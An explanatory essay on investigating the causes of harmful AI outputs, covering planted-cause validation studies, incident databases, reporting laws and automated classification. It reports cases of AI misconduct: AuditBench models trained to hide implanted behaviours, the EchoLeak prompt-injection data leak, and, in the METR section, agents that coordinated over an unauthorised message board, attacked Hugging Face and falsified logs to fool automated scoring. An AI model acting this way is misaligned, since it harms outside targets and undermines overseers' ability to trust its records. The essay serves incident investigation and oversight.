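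The hardest objection to answer is that a questionnaire is a substitute for experiments, so an investigator who can run the experiments doesn't need one. This is right for the clinic's two suspects, because the four harm rates contain all the information in the verdict "joint, both needed", and more. The form is useful for its other rows, which show what hasn't been tested. On a form for Grok's antisemitic posts, for example, the fine-tuning row would have read "pending", and readers would have seen at once that xAI had reported no test of its claim about the underlying model. The form also gives people without access to the model a list of what to ask for, though public reports alone would leave most of its rows empty.

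### Testing the form on planted causes

Drug scales have never had a proper test of accuracy because the true cause of a reaction is almost never known. Newer technology hasn't changed this. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that fills in the Naranjo scale. Its reference standard is a set of scores for 1,562 drug-event pairs, assigned by a junior assessor and reviewed by a senior expert.

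With AI systems, researchers can plant the cause themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They implanted the behaviours by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to admit to it.

These models would be a convenient start for a validation study, but they cover only one layer, and even there the label "fine-tuning" may be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models with a system prompt that gave them the name of a fictional AI, and some of the training documents described that AI's behaviour. The behaviour might be weaker or absent without the name, in which case fine-tuning and the prompt would be joint causes. Researchers would have to measure the behaviour with and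 without fine-tuning, and with and without the name in each case, before deciding on the right answer.

A full study could proceed as follows:

1. Build about 150 cases. Some have a single planted cause: a line in a system prompt, a false document, a high temperature, a serving bug that drops part of the context, a fine-tune, or, in small models, harmful pretraining data. Others have two causes that only work together, or two that are each enough. A few have no planted cause and produce the harm at a low natural rate.
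2. Measure the harm rates for every combination of the planted causes with thousands of runs, and keep the results secret. They are the truth for the study. The label alone is not enough, because a planted cause may not have been necessary for a particular reply.
3. Take one harmful output from each case and give investigators its log, with full access to the system in some cases and only the logs or the ability to send queries in others.
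4. Recruit investigators who had no part in designing the form. For each case, assign them at random to unaided judgement, the ten translated questions with Naranjo's weights, or the revised form, with two investigators per method.
5. Give everyone the same limited number of runs, because with an unlimited number they could simply repeat step 2.
6. Compare how often each method names the right layers, how often it accuses a layer that had no effect, and how well pairs of investigators agree.

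Step 6 needs to measure both missed causes and false blame, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Théophile, Arimone and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Three Methods (Consensual Expert Judgement, Algorithmic and Probabilistic Approaches)*, tested a French algorithm and a statistical method on 50 reports, using a panel of experts as the standard. The algorithm recognised 42% of the reactions that the experts blamed on the drug and cleared the drug in 92% of the others, while the statistical method recognised 96% and cleared the drug in only 42% of the others.

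About 80 cases per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% correct verdicts. Testing claims about joint causes alone would require about as many cases with joint causes, so these cases should make up at least half of the total.

Investigators have to use the form during the study, because a tool that works well by itself does not always improve an investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools for finding the hidden behaviours. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Some other tools produced accurate clues but did not help, because the investigator used them too little, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A form could fail in the same ways, for example if people spend their limited runs filling in easy rows.

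Planted causes may also be easier to find than natural ones. This happened with errors that researchers inserted into agents' records, which a word-counting program could detect. The study should include such a program as a baseline, and a second round on real incidents where the developers later established the cause by retraining or rollback. Such incidents are few, and most would come from the handful of companies that publish their investigations.

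## Whether incident databases can hold causal judgements

Developers rarely publish harm rates, so most people learn about harmful outputs from news articles and screenshots. Several organisations collect these reports in public databases. A database could record which layer caused each output and how strong the evidence is, but none of the best-known databases has a field for the layer. The table describes five of them. It mostly follows *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which surveys how organisations define, classify and report AI incidents.

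| Database | What it collects | What it records about causes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms, mostly from news articles | Labels from several taxonomies, one of them for technical failures, on some entries |
| OECD monitor | News reports of events in which AI led to harm or plausibly could have | Little beyond the condition for inclusion, that an AI system's development, use or malfunction played a part |
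| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Nothing systematic that would identify a layer |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in AI systems that could lead to harm | Nothing systematic that would identify a layer |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries from the AI Incident Database, classified by a language model | Who or what caused the risk, whether it was intentional, whether it arose before or after deployment, and a list of possible causes |

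The causal fields in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* are easy to fill in but coarse. A flawed fine-tune and a careless line in a system prompt would probably both count as an unintentional fault of the AI after deployment. An older version of the tracker classified 51% of incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. Nearly all harm occurs after release, wherever its cause lies, so the 2% figure doesn't show that training rarely causes harm.

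The entries are also a skewed sample. Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 cases, found that causes inside companies and government bodies were underrepresented because these organisations disclose so little. A screenshot can show a user's strange request but not a bad batch of training data, so counting causes in public reports would overstate how often users are at fault.

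### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

The AI Incident Database's taxonomy of technical causes is called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed it for reports with few technical details, and describe it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. An annotator works through three steps:

1. Identify the system's goal, such as translation, which the report nearly always makes clear.
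2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use their labels and technical knowledge to infer the method, such as a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models).
3. Use the goal, the method and the failure labels on similar incidents to infer the technical failure, such as "distributional bias", which roughly means unrepresentative training data.

Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a potential failure as one that "probably" did. Annotators attach the passages that support a label and can add their reasoning, so readers can see why they chose it.

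The weak point is the use of earlier labels. If annotators label the first few chatbot incidents "distributional bias", later annotators will see it as the usual failure of chatbots and may repeat the label, even though nobody has tested the systems. Earlier incidents whose causes were established can help answer WHO's "Can it?" question, but a GMF label answers "Did it?", which is about the particular incident.

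Pittaras and McGregor write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents, yet annotators often label them "known". On the current GMF page, the five most common known failures have 232 labels in total, and the five most common potential failures have 110. This is partly because several "failures" describe the incident rather than its cause. "Unsafe exposure or access" and "misinformation generation hazard" are among the five most common known failures, and a reader can often recognise either from a news article without learning why the incident happened.

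Coverage is low. The first version covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. By the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), annotators had labelled 188 of more than 750 incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) shows that the database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. If nobody has labelled more since, coverage is back to about 12%. Many of the labelled cases involve cars and cameras rather than language models. The GMF page lists 37 incidents with autonomous driving as the known goal and 18 with a chatbot.

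Even a correct label may be too broad to guide a repair. The database lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. Ezell and colleagues point out that better information could show, for example, whether the instructions to human raters had biased the feedback used in training. Other entries involve no technical failure. A deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake is working as designed. According to the older version of the MIT tracker, making deepfake videos was the most common purpose of the systems in the database.

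GMF's failure labels appear to have no published kappa. Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising a different taxonomy, for types of harm, reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it.

People can agree closely about causes when they have a company's internal records. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four kinds of root cause. When they relabelled 31 of them, kappa was 0.89. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.93 for a similar exercise. Both studies covered service failures rather than harmful outputs, and the raters had refined their categories together, as the designers of the Liverpool tool had. Annotators working from news articles would probably agree less.

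Paeth and colleagues also argue that it may be impossible to tell whether a harm would have occurred without the AI system. That is fair for a car crash, which nobody can repeat, but too pessimistic for a chatbot if somebody has kept the model version and the context, because an investigator can then resample the conversation.

### Scoring a public report

Suppose a newspaper had reported the clinic's case. It prints the patient's screenshot and notes that the developer had released a new fine-tune a few days earlier. The journalist doesn't know that the clinic rewrote its system prompt in the same week. With the ten translated questions and Naranjo's weights, the new fine-tune gets these points:

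| Question | Evidence in the article | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Timing | The harmful reply followed the release | +2 |
| 10. Objective record | A screenshot | +1 |
| 3, 4, 6 and 8. Dechallenge, rechallenge, placebo, dose-response | None; nobody outside could run the tests | 0 |
| 5. Alternative causes | Don't know | 0 |
| 7. Active | No log shows which version answered | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3, possible** |
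| 1. Previous reports | Others have shown that this version gives such advice | +1 |
| 9. Earlier failures | The clinic's chatbot has done something similar before with this version | +1 |
| **Highest total** | | **5, probable** |

Even the 3 points are generous, since question 10 requires a complete log and a screenshot may leave out most of the conversation. The two extra points could both come from one earlier incident. If the rater answers "yes" to question 5 because other causes are plausible, the highest total falls to 4, which rates only as "possible".

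The larger problem is that the system prompt isn't listed as a possible cause. The harm rates showed that the harmful reply usually required both the fine-tuning and the system prompt change, but the article mentions only the fine-tuning. A database that recorded "fine-tuning, probable" would name one of the two causes, but only because that change was public. The revised form would mark most of its rows "pending" or "unassessable", which is less satisfying but would show readers that nobody had tested the system prompt.

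To hold a causal verdict that others can check, a database entry would need several fields that are now missing:

- the exact version of the model, system prompt and serving software, and the decoding settings
- the full context, or a note of who holds it
- the number of attempts that the user made
- for each layer that somebody tested, the replacement, the number of runs, and the harm rate with and without the layer
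- who ran the tests and what access they had
- the date of the verdict, along with any earlier ones

The last field matters because Anthropic changed its interpretation of its 2026 incidents within six weeks. The AI Incident Database could store conflicting causal judgements without much redesign, because it already hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently.

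Databases need to record more than one causal judgement for a long incident. Paeth and colleagues note that a system may go through several versions while an incident continues, so a cause identified in the first month may no longer apply by the last.

### What an investigator would need to see

Some of the missing fields depend on records that only developers and deployers have. Ezell and colleagues group the records an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table matches these records to the layers.

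| Layer | Records |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Exact model version; a log of changes to training data, feedback and learning methods; access to the model |
| System prompt | The text that the model received |
| User input | The user's messages, with timestamps and anonymised session identifiers |
| Other context | Web pages, documents and tool results; each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before, during and after use |
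| Decoding | Temperature, random seed and other settings |
| Serving software | Inputs and outputs of each component, including filters; a log of code changes |

They also want the model's written reasoning, which helps investigators form hypotheses about any layer. They propose that incident reports include the less sensitive items by default, such as the model version, the temperature and a redacted log. Companies would keep the rest and show it to investigators on request. Companies would also keep logs for longer when agents handle money, use people's accounts or read material about weapons.

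Public accounts of EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, don't fully explain why it worked. Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software had neither filtered out the malicious instructions nor blocked the leak of private data. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first model fault, while the second might need more training.

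There are serious objections to keeping and sharing all this. Logs contain personal information, and removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered identities from anonymised data. A company that records the cause of an incident may create evidence for a lawsuit against it, and Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages thorough reporting. Companies regard their prompts, code and training methods as trade secrets, and publishing the text of a successful attack would help other attackers.

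These objections apply much more strongly to logs than to test results. A result such as "Old system prompt, 1,000 runs, 4% harmful" contains nothing about the patient and very little about the prompt. A company or regulator could keep the conversation private and still publish the harm rates. Readers would have to trust whoever ran the tests, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to investigate AI incidents in depth. But outsiders could at least see from the harm rates which layers nobody had tested.

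### Six days inside OpenAI

In August 2026, two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, went to OpenAI's premises to examine how agents running on its models had attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in July. They had far more access than any incident database has. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

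The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They substantially expanded and revised their report as they received more data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them a second set of 1,196, selected by whether the agent had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 transcripts in total. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the report would have described only a fraction of the agents, selected because their transcripts showed signs of intrusion.

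The investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, on matters such as the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators couldn't pursue this.

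They also couldn't rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This limits the answer to one of the seven questions, whether the test had contributed. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and METR concludes that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but checking it would require giving the same model only solvable tasks and measuring how often it still cheats. On the revised form, both the impossible tasks and the training would be marked "pending", since OpenAI could reactivate the model and run the tests.

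Agents had falsified log entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Judging by their written reasoning, they were trying to fool the test's automated scoring rather than human investigators. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

METR had a partial check because the message board and the transcripts were separate records. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A database entry about an agent should therefore record where the agent's logs came from and whether the agent could have altered them.

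Another weakness was that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators took some time to notice mistakes it made, and its readings often reflected the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledges that wanting to avoid deterring other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. This candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows that relying on companies for access can affect what investigators publish.

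### What the law requires

Laws can require companies to report what they would rather not share, but the current ones cover only severe incidents.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
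| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

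Article 73 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies are therefore unlikely to owe reports under Article 73 before December 2027.

If the clinic's patient stopped the anticoagulant and had a stroke, the EU's definition of a serious incident would cover it, provided the chatbot counted as high-risk. California's definition almost certainly would not, because one patient's stroke is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control over the model. If the patient had ignored the advice, neither law would require a report, even though the cause of the bad advice would have been the same.

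Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's template begins with open questions, including "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. This suits AI incidents, because a proper set of tests is unlikely to be ready within 15 days. But an open question with little guidance may get an uninformative answer.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models. Under its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, developers would report the chain of events and "a root cause analysis", including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on. A developer could presumably have satisfied the draft with a paragraph of opinion. As a minimum,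 regulators could ask for the revised form, or something like it, with one row per layer and a reason for every empty row.

In a reporting framework that the OECD proposed in 2025, reporters state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose from categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The "contributing factor" option allows for joint causes, but none of the questions calls for a measurement.

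### Looking for disproportion instead

Drug regulators can instead collect reports without judging the cause of each one, then look for patterns. The US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) contains no causality assessments for individual cases, according to *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre … Causality Assessment* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Analysts check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

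The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one model, of which 30 concern dangerous medical advice, and 1,000 reports about all other models, of which 50 do:

$$\text{reporting ratio} = \frac{30/200}{50/1000} = \frac{15\%}{5\%} = 3$$

The 95% interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.6, so chance is a poor explanation. But a ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the model gives dangerous medical advice three times as often as others do. The database contains no count of harmless conversations, so nobody can calculate a harm rate from it. The ratio only compares what people report, and several things can distort it:

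- **Use.** If hospitals favour this model, more of its conversations will be about medicine, and so will more of its failures.
- **Duplicates.** Suppose that 21 of the 30 reports describe the same patient. Counting that patient once leaves 10 medical reports out of 180, and the ratio falls to 1.1.
- **Publicity.** After a widely read story about one bad answer, people look for others from the same model and report them.
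- **Masking.** If the same model attracts 400 extra reports about copyright, the medical share falls to 30 of 600, or 5%, and the ratio is 1. The danger to patients has not changed.

Duplicates are a large problem. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database, about four per incident. The database groups its own reports, but anyone who combines several databases has to repeat the work. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 1,901 incidents. It joins records that share an identifier or a web address, groups similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and uses a language model to identify which ones describe the same event.

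A high ratio singles out a product without showing which layer caused the harm. Analysts could narrow the search by comparing deployers, much as vaccine investigators compare places that received the same batch. If one company's chatbot attracts many reports of bad medical advice and other products built on the same model attract few, the company's prompt, documents or users are more likely to be the cause than the weights. This comparison is possible only if the reports include both the product and the model version.

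The method also needs many reports. FAERS received about 1.5 million cases in 2024, while the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. At those rates, FAERS receives roughly 2,500 times as many reports a year. Most combinations of model and harm would have only a handful of reports, too few for a useful ratio. Developers could learn much more from their own user complaints, because they also know how many conversations each version handled.

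Large collections of reports still lack the strongest evidence about individual cases. Ha, Kim and colleagues found evidence of a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 (0.4%) of the cases from 2024. Rechallenge is much easier for AI, so people running an incident database could reasonably expect far more of these results if they asked developers for them.

### Whether a language model could assign the verdicts

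If databases grow, people won't have time to read every report, and language models already do some of the classification. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the MIT tracker, in which a Claude model summarises and classifies each incident, then rates the severity of the harm in a separate step. The second step uses only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points.

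There is still little evidence for the tracker's accuracy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states on one page that, in a study it had yet to publish, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Another page, *How is AI harming us?*, states that nobody has completed a systematic validation. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of 10 incidents. Even a perfect score on 10 incidents would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%.

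Models may do well at coding harms, which news reports usually describe. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had a model and several people decide which incidents belonged in a count of injuries from autonomous vehicles. The average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people, but there were too few raters to show that the model was as good as a person. Causes are harder to code because news reports usually don't include them.

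Two drug-safety studies tested language models on causal judgements. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini 150 reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and asked them to judge causality using WHO's vaccine algorithm.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
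| Agreed with human experts | 71% | 53% |
| Followed the algorithm's steps | 34% | 7% |
| Gave inconsistent answers | 8.0% | 46.7% |

The models often reached the same verdict as the experts without following the procedure meant to justify it. This would be a serious fault in a database, because others need the recorded reasons to check a verdict.

Ha, Kim and colleagues used newer models and gave them tidier data. Three experts sorted 337 drug-event pairs into the WHO-UMC causality categories, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.76. Two OpenAI and two Google models then did the same with six styles of prompt, and their kappa against the experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. Repeated runs of the same model sometimes gave different results, even at a temperature of 0.

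The best model matched the experts on 92% of "certain" verdicts and 91% of "unlikely" ones, but on only 28% of "possible" ones. It labelled 41% of those "unlikely" and 32% "probable". The newspaper report about the clinic, with 3 points, was also rated "possible", and most public reports of AI incidents would probably fall into the same category. An automated coder would therefore be least reliable on the most common verdict.

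OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better, but even a stronger model can't recover an unpublished system prompt. Any cause it assigns from a news article alone is the same kind of guess as a GMF annotator's.

The model could more safely extract what the report contains, such as dates, product names, model versions and any tests run, and mark the other fields as missing. It could also group duplicates and suggest layers for a person to investigate. Mylius's tool already stores a short justification for every classification, and a link to the supporting passage would make each entry quicker to check.
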